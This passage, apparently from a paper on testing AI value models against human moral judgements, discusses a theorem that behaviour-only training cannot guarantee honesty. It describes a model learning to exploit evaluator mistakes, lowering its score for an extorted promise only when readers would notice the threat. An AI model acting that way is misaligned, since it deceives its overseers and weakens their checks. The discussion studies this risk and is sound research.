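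A training method that depends only on behaviour, and would accept any system that does perfectly in training, provably can't guarantee an honest system. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does perfectly by the evaluator's standard will copy those mistakes.

The theorem is about training for honesty, but it also matters for testing value models. A value model is supposed to copy human judgement, and people's verdicts depend on what they notice. Suppose one model lowers its score for raking whenever the promise was extorted, and another lowers it only when readers would notice the extortion. The models agree whenever the threat is obvious. If the neighbour's threat is one polite remark in a long story, most readers may miss it, and fresh human judgements would then favour the second model, which is the wrong one. In the fourth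 test, a search could even select the answers that hide a threat best.

The researchers can partly avoid this because they write the stories, so they know who threatened whom and can point it out to the judges. For an agent acting in the world, there may be nobody who knows. The theorem also shows only that such training may produce the wrong system, not how likely this is. It doesn't cover methods that favour some systems over others that behave equally well in training, such as building in a gate or rejecting models whose internal activity shows none. So the result limits what behavioural tests can certify and gives some support for looking inside a model, but it doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence.

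### Disagreements that would remain

The experiment would not settle whether the man's reason is his promise (Dancy) or his free promise (Raz), because both descriptions give the same scores. It could measure how many people prefer each description, but a majority could be mistaken about what a reason is.

The experiment also wouldn't settle what makes an act right. Dreier and Portmore could agree on the outcome of every test and still disagree about whether two theories that give the same verdicts are really different. And since the experiment uses human judgement as its standard, it can't show that human judgement is correct. If most people thought a solemn oath was binding even when extorted, the additive model would score better, but a philosopher who thought those people were wrong would have no reason to change her mind.
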